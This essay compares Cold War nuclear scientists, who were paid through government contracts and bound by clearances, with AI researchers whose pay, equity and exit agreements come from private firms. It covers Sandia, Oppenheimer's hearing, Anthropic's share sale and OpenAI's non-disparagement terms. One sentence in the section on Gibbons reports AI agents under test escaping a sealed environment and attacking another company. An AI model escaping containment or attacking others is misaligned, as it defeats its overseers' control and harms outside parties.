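# How privately employed AI researchers differ from the government scientists of the Cold War

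## What is being compared, and why do people compare it?

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often compare the researchers who build today's most capable AI systems with the physicists, chemists and engineers who built the first atomic bombs and then tried to shape what governments did with them. Members of both groups thought their work might endanger the world but carried on with it. However, the atomic scientists worked in a secret programme that the United States government ran and paid for, while most leading AI researchers work for private firms that sell what they make. Anyone who tells AI researchers to learn from the atomic scientists is therefore assuming that those scientists' experience of power did not depend on working for a government, which may be true of only some of that experience.

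### From the Manhattan Project to the Atomic Energy Commission

The first evidence of nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, came in December 1938. Within months, physicists in several countries saw that a chain reaction might power a bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, drafted by the émigré physicists Leo Szilard and Eugene Wigner, that described this possibility. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology on how earlier generations governed new inventions, begins its account in June 1942, when the Allies combined a patchwork of study groups into the Manhattan Project. The FBI and military intelligence checked the researchers' backgrounds. The commanding officer, General Leslie Groves, limited what any one person could know about the whole project, and remote plants at Oak Ridge in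 Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State made the fissionable material. J. Robert Oppenheimer led the design of the bombs at Los Alamos, New Mexico. The project tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945, and in August American aircraft dropped two more on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the American nuclear program from the Army to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The AEC started work in January 1947 and controlled American nuclear technology until 1975.

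Some of the scientists went on designing weapons. Edward Teller had brought the idea of a hydrogen bomb to a meeting that Oppenheimer called in Berkeley in July 1942, according to Diario Las Américas' *La lección que la inteligencia artificial no quiere aprender*, and the United States tested the first one in November 1952. Others became cleared advisers, who had official access to nuclear secrets and advised the government in private. Oppenheimer, the most prominent of them, was the government's leading technical adviser on nuclear weapons policy for five years after the war, writes von Hippel (2024), and that career ended with a security hearing in 1954, after he had recommended against the hydrogen bomb.

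A third role was public campaigner. Manhattan Project scientists founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists in November 1945, according to its successor organisation, FAS (2026). Its members lobbied for civilian rather than military control of atomic energy, with some early success. Many wanted to go further and put the technology under international control, drawing on a belief that science belongs to no one nation. According to an article in Inkstick, they briefly influenced policy at the highest levels. The FBI and the House Committee on Un-American Activities soon targeted the federation and smeared several members with selective leaks and allegations of communist sympathies, according to Issues in Science and Technology.

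### AI researchers and the firms they work for

An AI company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is a private firm that trains the most capable AI models. Training means adjusting billions of numbers in a computer program until it predicts huge quantities of text and other data well. Further training rewards the program for following instructions and completing tasks. AI researchers design these training runs, write the software for them and test the resulting models. Some specialise in safety and check, for instance, whether a model could help somebody build a weapon or whether it does what its makers intended. The company sells access to the finished model to the public, businesses and governments.

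In 2023, firms produced 51 notable machine-learning models and governments produced two. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) cites this count as evidence of how much of the AI industry is in private hands.

The heads of these firms have done much to spread the nuclear comparison. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian summary of a *Foreign Affairs* article, reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic recommends Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* to his employees and has likened himself to Szilard. Sam Altman of OpenAI frequently points to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, when people ask him how to regulate AI. When an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he worried about ending up like Oppenheimer, he recommended an international institution and gave the IAEA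 as his example, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025).

Officials draw different lessons from the same history. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) notes that the US Secretary of Energy, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. He meant a national effort to beat a rival, which is close to the opposite of what Szilard's admirers remember Szilard for. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, written by a historian, reports from experience that people who make the comparison usually give two reasons: both technologies can do great good and great harm, and choices still matter now, as they did in the 1940s.

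### Influence, co-optation and credibility

Three words carry most of the argument about scientists and power, and all three are easy to use loosely.

Scientists have influence when their actions change a decision. A seat on a committee or an hour with the president counts only if it leads to a different decision. The change doesn't have to be the one the scientists wanted. From the spring of 1939 Szilard pressed his colleagues to stop publishing on fission, and some journals held papers back. The Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues noticed that fission papers were disappearing from the *Physical Review*, took this as confirmation that the weapon was a serious prospect, and redoubled their efforts to persuade Moscow. If *Issues in Science and Technology* has this right, Szilard's campaign had influence, and part of it helped the Soviets.

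People usually conclude from the nuclear case that scientists' influence depends on access, which officials can grant and withdraw. Oppenheimer had more access than any other scientist until 1954, when he lost all of it. Posner (2026) writes in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* that even the wartime scientists felt impotent, because they understood the risks better than anyone but had no authority to set limits. That is too bleak as a general rule, since von Hippel, who writes about the same generation, finds that some of the scientists who tried to change nuclear weapons policy succeeded.

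Co-optation happens when people who join an institution to restrain it come to serve its aims. The definition requires a change of purpose, so it excludes Teller, who wanted a bigger bomb from the start. The lesson is that insiders adapt to the institution, and the historian Benjamin Wilson's recent book *Strange Stability* offers some support for it. Matias (2026) summarises Wilson's account of Cold War experts at universities and think tanks who advised the government, campaigned for arms control in public and worked for weapons-makers in private, and who gained power and money by doing so. Such overlapping roles give people a motive to adapt, but they do not show that any particular adviser's views changed. To establish that, a historian would need to know what the adviser thought beforehand.

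Credibility is the degree to which decision-makers and the public believe what a scientist says about a technology. The nuclear case shows that a scientist's authority depends on both technical standing and apparent independence. At the Berkeley meeting of 1942, Teller raised the fear that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and Hans Bethe, another physicist in the room, found unjustified assumptions in his calculations. Very few people alive could have checked either man's work, so others had to rely on their technical standing. The attacks on the Federation of Atomic Scientists show how much independence mattered. Investigators questioned the members' loyalties rather than their physics, presumably because the public won't believe a physicist it takes for somebody's agent, however good the physics is.

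### What scholars have done with the analogy

A sizeable literature now uses nuclear history to think about AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) is a systematic review of 43 English-language articles, preprints and policy reports. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for works that combined "artificial intelligence" with nuclear terms such as "arms control" or "nonproliferation", then followed up the reference lists of what she found. She included works that aimed mainly to offer insight into AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, which she defined broadly enough to include Cold War arms races. She excluded works that engaged too thinly with any nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations about AI, or only argued that existing treaties or laws should cover particular uses of it.

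She sorted them by the problem each was written to solve. Some cover the early development of a transformative technology, from the discovery of fission to the first attempts at control. Examples are Grace's 2015 study of Szilard and work by Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) on the years 1944 to 1951, when great powers seriously discussed handing all dangerous nuclear activity to an international body. The formal version of that idea, the Baruch Plan, failed at the United Nations. Other works deal with international security and strategy. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), for example, adapt mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which states refrain from rushing to build superintelligence because their rivals could attack the computing infrastructure it needs.

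The remaining areas are international institutions, where much of the debate concerns an "IAEA for AI", and domestic safety regulation. Writers on domestic regulation borrow more from nuclear power than from nuclear weapons. One proposal would require AI developers, like reactor operators, to show in advance that certain risks stay below a fixed threshold.

In response to the common complaint that nuclear technology and AI are too different for the comparison to help, Hatz argues that most authors are not trying to copy nuclear policy and do not need a close likeness for their purposes. They can use nuclear terms such as deterrence and stability to state exactly how AI differs. They can also learn from nuclear policy's failures. The Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, so a plan that locks in one country's lead in AI will probably look no fairer to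 its rivals. Differences can be useful here too, by showing that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. Finally, the comparison makes it more acceptable to discuss drastic ideas about AI, because serious people once discussed equally drastic ideas about nuclear weapons.

This is a good argument, but the sample behind it excluded works that made no recommendations, so the 43 lean towards authors who found the comparison useful. The review is therefore a better guide to how people can use the analogy than to how often it misleads them. Hatz also repeats a more basic worry from Zaidi and Dafoe, that there was only one nuclear revolution and nobody can safely generalise from a single case.

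Klyman and Piliero set out the full case against comparing AI with nuclear technology. They grant one fortunate similarity, that both need scarce physical inputs (enriched uranium or plutonium for a bomb, advanced chips for a large model), but see no other important ones. Nuclear engineers can run a power station without making bomb-grade material, they argue, but AI's helpful and harmful uses can't be separated that way, and a system that finds a new drug could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Reactors and centrifuges are hard to move unnoticed, while anyone can copy a model once a developer has released it openly. AI development is also spread across many firms and countries. They would rather borrow from agreements on cyberspace, outer space and biological weapons, which restrict behaviour instead of access to a technology. AI Frontiers adds that a country either has a nuclear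 weapon or does not, whereas AI gains strategic value by degrees.

Yet after explaining why AI is different, Klyman and Piliero recommend that the United States and China share safety technology, as the Americans once shared with the Soviet Union the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of a warhead. This recommendation draws on nuclear history, so their objections do little to weaken Hatz's point.

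Gibbons writes more directly about the people involved. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of AI companies decide more or less alone whether to release a powerful model. But voters elect the president and Congress can impeach one, while AI executives have no democratic mandate and answer to investors. She observes that their employees ask for regulation and resign in public, yet the same executives keep making the decisions. Her other objection is about "surety", the nuclear services' term for the assurance that weapons are safe, secure and under positive control. Governments guard warheads so that nobody else can get at them, while AI companies make their money by distributing models quickly and widely. In her article for War on the Rocks, she cites an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a supposedly sealed environment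 and attacked another company, Hugging Face.

### From the technology to the people

Most of this debate compares technologies and treaties. Whether software is harder to count than uranium matters a great deal to a treaty negotiator, but it has little bearing on whether a researcher who objects to her employer's plans will get a hearing, or on whether she will still object after five years on the payroll. Those questions require comparing the scientists' circumstances, about which less has been written. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) does at least argue that governing AI domestically is more urgent than building international frameworks.

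In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) compares the scientists themselves with AI developers. He searched Rhodes's history for the reasons Szilard, Teller, Oppenheimer, Niels Bohr and others kept building something they feared, and these struck him as eerily similar to what AI developers say now. This is evidence about motives, but two groups with the same motives can still have quite different means of affecting the outcome, depending on who pays them and who can overrule them.

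Several writers see a large difference on this point. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* calls the development of AI and of nuclear technology "polar opposites" because the US government initiated, oversaw and then controlled nuclear technology. This is fair except for "initiated", which is a stretch. Leo Szilard, a physicist outside government, drafted the 1939 letter that alerted Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb. In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) attributes the difference to political economy, saying that private fortunes and elaborate financing drive AI. He repeats a colleague's remark that a decision to wind down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash.

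The nuclear lessons need to be tested against four differences: employer, state monopoly, clearance and speed. Public money funded atomic scientists' salaries, even at government-owned laboratories that a university or company ran, while AI researchers work for firms and often own a small stake in them. The American government had a legal monopoly on the bomb's essential materials, but no government has one on the chips, talent and knowledge that go into AI. Atomic scientists needed a clearance, which officials could revoke, whereas an AI researcher's access depends mainly on the employer. AI also moves so fast that Hatz suspects the most relevant precedent may change before scholars finish studying it. Speed may be the smallest of the four differences, however, since less than seven years separated the first evidence of fission from the bomb test in New Mexico.

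## Who employed the scientists then, and who employs them now?

The people who made the bombs during the Cold War generally drew their pay from a university or a company, so the usual description of Cold War scientists as government employees is mostly false. It is broadly true that AI researchers work for firms. In its January 1951 report to Congress, the Atomic Energy Commission (1951) wrote that its programme, probably more than any other in the federal government, ran "through contracts with private industry rather than by direct Government operation". It expected a new uranium plant in Kentucky to need up to 10,000 construction workers and then 1,600 people to run it. Contractors would build and run the plant, and the Commission itself would be represented by an area office that reported to Oak Ridge.

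The difference between the two groups is therefore more likely to lie in how the government kept control of a weapons programme whose staff it did not employ, since the legal employer can't explain it.

### How a contractor-operated laboratory worked

A contractor-operated laboratory belongs to the government, but a university or company runs it and hires the staff. The Army built the Manhattan Project this way, and the AEC kept the system. The University of California ran Los Alamos, Union Carbide ran Oak Ridge, and DuPont ran Hanford until General Electric took over. In 1949, the telephone company AT&T agreed to manage Sandia, in Albuquerque, without profit. *Contracting in the National Interest* (Furman, 1988) describes the Sandia contract in enough detail to show who controlled what.

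Sandia started in 1945 as an outpost of Los Alamos that assembled bombs and made parts for them. The University of California ran both laboratories, but its regents held that an academic institution should have nothing to do with ordnance in peacetime, though the university continued to run Los Alamos. The AEC wanted factory managers because its inspectors had discovered that there was no large stock of finished bombs, as everyone had assumed there was. At the AEC's request, President Harry Truman wrote to the head of AT&T on 13 May 1949 and offered him the chance to render "an exceptional service in the national interest". According to Sandia Lab News (2019), the laboratory took its motto from that phrase.

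Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, set up a subsidiary called Sandia Corporation, which took over on 1 November. Only 14 of its 1,742 employees then came from AT&T's companies. Nearly all the others had worked for the university the day before, so moving from a public university to a private company may have changed little for them besides their employer's name.

The government owned the laboratory's site, which was on a military reservation, and even its furniture. Western Electric paid $1,000 for all the shares in Sandia Corporation, which put the money into savings bonds. When a US marshal came on legal business in 1979, staff took him to the treasurer's office and showed him the company's only asset, a $1,000 bond in a box.

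Sandia Corporation signed the pay cheques, but the money came from a government bank account. The AEC paid every cost except those resulting from wilful misconduct or bad faith by the officers in charge. It also bore the risk. Western Electric's lawyer worried that the AEC's budget might not cover the kind of disaster that could happen. The Comptroller General, who ruled on government spending, then accepted that the AEC could promise to pay for injuries and damage to outsiders, even if the contractor's negligence had caused them and even if the bill exceeded the sum authorised for the contract.

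The company had considerable freedom in how it did the work. Western Electric's negotiator thought the whole contract should fit on about a page, and he persuaded the AEC to ask for "good industrial practice" instead of listing permitted costs. But the government decided what the work was, and no contractor had to decide whether the country should have the hydrogen bomb. On 31 January 1950, Truman directed the AEC to continue work on all forms of atomic weapon, including the hydrogen bomb. In July he asked Congress for $260 million, mainly for new plants. In November the AEC announced that DuPont would design, build and run one of them in South Carolina. Days later Truman asked for another $1.05 billion, and Congress approved slightly more.

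The results belonged to the government as well. A Sandia employee who invented something at work had to report it to the AEC, which alone decided whether to seek a patent and who would hold it. The company had to hand over its drawings, data and correspondence on request. AT&T got a licence to use the government's patents on Sandia inventions, but until 1983 the only thing it could sell to the laboratory at a profit was communications equipment.

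### What the contractors got out of it

DuPont had already shown that a company would do this work for almost no profit. It built the $350 million plutonium plant at Hanford for a fee of $1, and Time's *How to Make a Buck* reports that DuPont waited a long time to receive it. The government paid all the costs, including the salaries of DuPont's employees. DuPont then accepted the same terms, including the $1 fee, for the hydrogen bomb plant.

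The companies had reasons besides patriotism for refusing a profit. Critics between the wars had called DuPont a merchant of death, and AT&T's president, Leroy Wilson, feared similar publicity. Refusing a fee also gave AT&T bargaining power. James McCormack, the general who ran the AEC's weapons division, wanted to pay a fee so that he could hold AT&T accountable for its mistakes. AT&T refused it and asked in return for freedom to run the laboratory its own way.

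Some contractors did earn a profit. Furman notes that the contract for Hanford and for a laboratory at Schenectady, New York, paid costs plus a fixed fee. However, a contractor on a fixed fee earns no more if the government likes the product very much.

AT&T had something larger at stake than a fee, because in January 1949 the Justice Department had sued to break up the combination of companies that made AT&T suitable to run Sandia. Wilson wanted to be sure that taking on the laboratory would not hurt the company in court. He recorded that David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, had hinted that the department did not mean to press the case. The department did press it, but the 1956 settlement let AT&T keep Western Electric. Furman, whose history Sandia published, thinks AT&T had little to gain from the contract except the government's goodwill. That seems too kind to AT&T, since goodwill is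 valuable to a company the government is suing. The engineers in Albuquerque got none of that value, because they owned no part of AT&T's subsidiary.

### The advisers and their university posts

Many of the scientists who advised on nuclear policy did not depend on a weapons contractor for their living. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took outside advice from a General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired. In 1949, when the committee opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, its members included the professors Enrico Fermi of Chicago and I. I. Rabi of Columbia, and the presidents of Harvard and the California Institute of Technology. Oppenheimer directed the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and kept that post after he lost his clearance in 1954. A university post gave a physicist an income and a public platform that the AEC could not directly take away.

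This independence had limits. Glenn Seaborg, another member, was a professor at Berkeley, part of the university that ran Los Alamos, and some academic physicists earned consulting fees from weapons makers. Oliver Buckley, also on the committee, headed AT&T's Bell Telephone Laboratories and already knew the background from his committee work when Truman's letter about Sandia reached him. So advisers and contractors overlapped in the Cold War programme too. Still, a majority of the committee could vote against the largest weapons project of the day without putting their employers' income at risk.

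### Where AI researchers work

The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago summarises research that matched publication records with US Census data on employers and earnings for 42,000 AI researchers. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Eastwood's *Study: Industry now dominates AI research* reports that about 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in private industry, compared with 20% two decades earlier. Over roughly the same period, the number of research faculty at universities stayed about the same, while industry hiring rose eightfold.

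Industry's share is much higher among the people who build the largest models. According to Eastwood's article on a paper in *Science*, industry's share of the largest models is 96%. These figures date from the early 2020s, but nothing suggests that universities or governments have caught up. When the AI commentator Zvi compared new models on a widely used index in November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led two other companies' models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by three points and Google's Gemini 4 Neon by four.

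Purely academic work still dominates the AI literature, however, according to Houssard's *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025), which examined about 9,000 AI papers with published code. Papers written jointly by academics and company researchers did better, and tended to address questions that interested the companies. The claim that AI researchers work for firms is therefore almost entirely right about those who train the leading models, and about two-thirds right about the field as a whole.

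There are still plenty of AI professors, but a university post gives them less access to leading work in their field than it gave Fermi. Fermi could be a professor in Chicago and, with a clearance, see inside the weapons programme. An AI professor can't build a leading model at a university because the computing costs too much. In 2021 the federal government, excluding the Defense Department, put $1.5 billion into academic AI research, as much as Google spent on DeepMind alone in 2019. AI professors are also becoming less financially independent of the companies. The Becker Friedman Institute reports that since 2017 a growing share of AI academics' earnings has come from second jobs.

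### Pay and equity

Universities can't match what companies pay. In 2001 the top 1% of AI researchers in industry earned $595,000 and the top 1% in universities earned $301,000, in 2015 dollars. By the end of the Census study the figures were $1.94 million and $392,000, so the ratio had grown from about two to one to about five to one. Researchers who left academia for good increased their earnings by 63% compared with similar researchers who moved between universities. The study's two decades ended about when the present boom began, and the gap at the top is probably wider now.

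A large part of the pay at the leading companies is equity, an ownership stake that employees usually receive over several years. Even administrative staff get it. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic IPO set to make thousands of employees millionaires* (2026) quotes a 2024 Anthropic advertisement for a job managing executives' calendars. The salary was $140,000 to $190,000, and the advertisement described equity as "a major component of the total compensation".

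Much of this equity consists of options, which let employees buy shares at a fixed price. The options Anthropic granted in 2024 had an average price of $1.30 a share. In November 2026 the company sold shares to the public for the first time, at $83 each. That price valued it at around $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. An employee with 100,000 of the 2024 options would have had a paper gain of about $8.2 million.

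Holders of Anthropic options had paper gains of $119 billion at the end of September. That averages more than $22 million for each of the company's roughly 5,300 employees, but the average is misleading because some of the options belong to people who have left, and the earliest employees hold the cheapest ones. The company had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so at least four in five of the present staff joined after that. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that some 2,800 current and former employees have at least $1 million in vested equity, which is already theirs to keep. Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimates that 598 people other than the founders have more than $100 million. Both firms used models, and Reuters could not verify their numbers.

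The founders are far richer. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has a 1.3% stake and a fortune of $19.8 billion at the sale price. Chris Olah, who leads the company's research on how its models work inside, has about $20 billion. That research is central to AI safety, and Olah, one of the world's best-known safety researchers, is also among the people with the most money to lose if Anthropic fails.

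Employees received little money directly from the share sale. Anthropic sold 956 million of the 980 million shares on offer and kept the proceeds, while existing shareholders sold the rest. But employees were now allowed to sell their shares on the open market in stages. They could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and up to another 35% after the company's results for 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* lists further dates well into 2027. After the early opportunities, most employees must use a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date at least 30 days ahead, or 60 days for many of them.

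Some employees had already sold shares. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reported that in 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back up to a fifth of the shares of anyone with two years' service, with a limit of $2 million per person. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) describes a second, much larger purchase in April 2026, in which selected shareholders, including employees, received $4.66 billion.

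It is hard to say whether all this makes researchers more or less independent. Unlike most physicists at Los Alamos, a researcher with several million dollars in the bank can afford to resign. But an employee who has sold a tenth of her shares still owns the rest, and they now have a public price that moves with the news. The trading plans prevent her from selling quickly if she discovers a dangerous flaw in a model, so publicity about the flaw would cost her money. According to Mint, one reason for the plans is that executives can speak openly to staff when nobody can trade on what they hear.

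A federal official with shares like these would normally have to stay out of decisions about the company, but Anthropic's researchers help make them. This doesn't prove that equity determines what they think, and one former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, has pledged to give his away. Anthropic is also an extreme case. The value of Google DeepMind employees' shares depends less on any one model because their parent company, Alphabet, has a huge advertising business.

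### Which difference goes deepest?

Knowing who employs a scientist doesn't tell us who funds the work, who buys it, who keeps the results or who gets rich if it succeeds.

| | Nuclear weapons work, around 1950 | Leading AI companies, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal employer | A university or company under contract to the AEC | A private company |
| Source of money | Congress, through the AEC | Investors and paying customers |
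| Customer | The US government | Businesses, the public and governments |
| Owner of the results | The government, with some licences for contractors | The company |
| Personal stake in success | Salary, reputation and career | The same, plus equity that can exceed a lifetime's salary |

Private employers were common in both periods. The deepest differences are the source of money, the customer, the ownership of results and the scientists' personal stake. Around 1950 the federal government paid for the weapons, was their only buyer and owned whatever the laboratories produced. If Truman had cancelled the hydrogen bomb, DuPont would have had no other buyer for it and no product of its own from the work.

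Anthropic, by contrast, could lose any one of its customers, including the US government, and carry on. It has raised $141.1 billion since its founding, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, and took in $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) counts more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over a year, and none accounted for more than a tenth of revenue.

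Anthropic can't carry on without growing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi estimates that the company has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. In his reading, its central business plan is to build AI that improves AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. Cold War weapons laboratories had to satisfy the Atomic Energy Commission and Congress, but they didn't have to fund their research through sales.

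Ownership of results affects researchers more directly because it determines what they can tell other people. The AI researchers in the Census study published 65% fewer papers a year and took out 530% more patents after moving permanently to industry. The atomic scientists could not publish their weapons work either, but the government imposed that restriction, whereas in AI the employer usually does.

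For an individual researcher, the biggest change is probably the personal stake. A physicist who argued for the hydrogen bomb might gain a bigger laboratory or a grateful patron in Washington, which were real temptations, but he had no equity in the bomb. Equity can also bring power that no atomic scientist had. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are supposed to hold the company to its public mission, but on Zvi's reading of the filing, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. At Sandia, Western Electric held all 100 shares, and the 1,742 people who worked there had no vote.

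## What does it cost a scientist to dissent or leave?

Employees without a vote can still object or resign, and some did in both periods. Atomic scientists who objected risked losing their security clearances and, with them, every job that required one. They risked prison if they told outsiders what they knew. AI researchers mostly risk money, and they can go to work for a competitor, which very few atomic scientists could do.

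### The case against Oppenheimer

In November 1953 William Borden, until recently the staff director of the congressional committee on atomic energy, wrote to the FBI that J. Robert Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets. On 21 December Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission and an early champion of the hydrogen bomb, told Oppenheimer that the Commission was suspending his clearance. He could avoid a hearing by resigning as a consultant. Oppenheimer refused, because resigning would have meant accepting that he was unfit to serve.

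The AEC's general manager, Kenneth Nichols, made 24 allegations against Oppenheimer in a letter. Twenty-three concerned Oppenheimer's left-wing associations and what he had told security officers about them. His wife, his brother and a former fiancée had all been Communists. The most damaging episode came in early 1943, when a friend, Haakon Chevalier, mentioned to him that an engineer they knew could pass technical information to the Soviets. Oppenheimer turned the idea down, but he waited months to report it, then invented part of the story and withheld Chevalier's name.

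The last allegation concerned the General Advisory Committee's advice in October 1949 against a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. Nichols alleged that Oppenheimer had continued to oppose the bomb after Truman approved it and had helped persuade other scientists not to work on it. The AEC already knew about most of the other allegations from 1947, when it reviewed his FBI file and confirmed his clearance.

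A three-man board heard Oppenheimer's case from 12 April to 6 May 1954. Gordon Gray, a university president and former Secretary of the Army, chaired it, and the other members were Thomas Morgan, a retired industrialist, and Ward Evans, a chemistry professor. The AEC called the hearing an inquiry, but its lawyer, Roger Robb, ran it like a prosecution. Before it began, the board spent a week with Robb reading FBI files that Oppenheimer's lawyer could not see because he had no clearance. The FBI was tapping Oppenheimer's telephones and sent Strauss reports of Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers.

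Most of the scientists who testified at Oppenheimer's security hearing defended him. Edward Teller said he thought Oppenheimer was loyal, but that he would rather see the country's vital interests "in hands which I understand better, and therefore trust more".

On 27 May the board voted 2 to 1 against restoring Oppenheimer's clearance. All three members thought he was loyal, but Gray and Morgan found that he had seriously disregarded the security system, was open to influence and had been less than candid with them. They also found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. They wrote that he was entitled to his opinion, but that the project would have moved faster if he had supported it enthusiastically. Evans dissented because the government had cleared Oppenheimer in 1947 on largely the same information.

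The commissioners voted 4 to 1 against Oppenheimer on 29 June, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire. The signatories of the majority opinion cited his associations and defects in his character, and denied that his views on the hydrogen bomb had counted against him. Henry Smyth, the only physicist on the Commission, dissented.

The majority's denial is hard to accept in full. Without the quarrel over the hydrogen bomb, Borden and Strauss would have had much less reason to reopen a case that the AEC had closed in 1947. But Oppenheimer's advice can't explain the outcome by itself. The other committee members at the 1949 meeting also opposed the crash programme, and they kept their clearances. Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi opposed it in stronger language than Oppenheimer, and Rabi later succeeded him as chairman. A scientist with a clean security file could oppose the bomb and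 keep his clearance. Oppenheimer's opponents could use his file against him, and plenty of physicists who had been young and left-wing in the 1930s had similar files.

### What the hearing did to other scientists

The AEC published the transcript after telling witnesses it would keep their testimony confidential. Hundreds of people at Los Alamos signed a protest. When Teller visited the laboratory that summer, Robert Christy, an old friend, refused to shake his hand. Many of Teller's colleagues shunned him for years, so a scientist could also suffer for siding with the government.

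Nobody can count the advisers who kept quiet after 1954 because of what had happened to Oppenheimer. Eminent ones went on speaking. Hans Bethe, who had testified for Oppenheimer, was advising Eisenhower by the end of the decade and arguing for a ban on nuclear tests. The fear was probably greater among people with less standing. Oppenheimer's younger brother Frank, also a physicist, had lost his post at the University of Minnesota in 1949 after admitting that he had once belonged to the Communist Party, and he spent years as a cattle rancher in Colorado. He was punished for his politics rather than for any advice about weapons, but a physicist deciding whether to speak up would have known that he could lose his career.

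In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the 1954 decision on his security clearance. Her department had inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons laboratories. She found that the process had been flawed and had broken the Commission's own rules, but she did not reconsider whether he should have had a clearance.

### Leaving Los Alamos

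Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos early in 1944 with the British team because he feared a German bomb. Late that year James Chadwick, who led the team, told him that the Germans had apparently given up, and Rotblat asked to go home. Security officers then produced a file and accused him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviets. By his own account, he showed that much of the file was false, but he had to promise not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. He let them think he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

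Historians usually describe Rotblat as the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project on grounds of conscience. Most of the details come from an essay he published in 1985, some forty years after he left. He suffered much less than Oppenheimer did. He returned to his university post in Liverpool, moved into medical physics and helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. In 1995 he and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize. His departure didn't slow work on the bomb, though. The project lost one physicist, and the others didn't know he had left in protest.

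Rotblat had promised only to keep quiet about his reasons, but the law covered everything he knew about the bomb, and Congress made it stricter after the war. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which included nearly all information about nuclear weapons. Anyone who disclosed such data with reason to believe that it would harm the United States or help a foreign country faced up to ten years in prison. Intending either result raised the maximum to 20 years, and if the intent was to injure the United States, a jury could recommend life imprisonment or death. No court ever imposed the death penalty under this act; Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, executed in 1953, were convicted under the older Espionage Act. Congress had spies in mind, but a scientist who wanted to warn the public about a particular weapon also had to consider these penalties.

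### How AI companies make dissent expensive

AI researchers can also go to prison for taking secrets. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of AI secrets on behalf of China, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. But a researcher who merely breaks her contract by talking usually faces a civil lawsuit, and the company's main leverage over her is financial.

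The company's hold on a researcher has three parts. A confidentiality term forbids her to reveal what she has learned at work. A non-disparagement clause forbids her to criticise the company, even if every fact she relies on is public. Equity makes it costly to leave or to break either promise. An employee who leaves halfway through a four-year grant keeps the vested part, about half, and loses the rest.

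Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees could also lose their vested equity if they refused to sign exit papers promising never to criticise the company and not to reveal the promise. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from the occasional sales where holders of its private shares could cash out, and their shares would be worth little to them if they couldn't sell.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing. *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*, by the law firm KKC, mentions anonymous clients who broke their agreements or gave up vested equity so that they could speak. KKC represents whistleblowers for a living and wants a new law, but its account fits what is known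 about the contracts.

After journalists published the terms in May 2024, Sam Altman apologised. OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity, and it released former employees from the non-disparagement clause unless it bound both sides. The law gave Kokotajlo little protection, and he kept his money because of the bad publicity for OpenAI.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticizing the company over risks, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked the companies not to retaliate against employees who go public after other channels have failed. This last request went furthest, because it would let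 employees decide when the internal process had failed and they could disclose confidential information.

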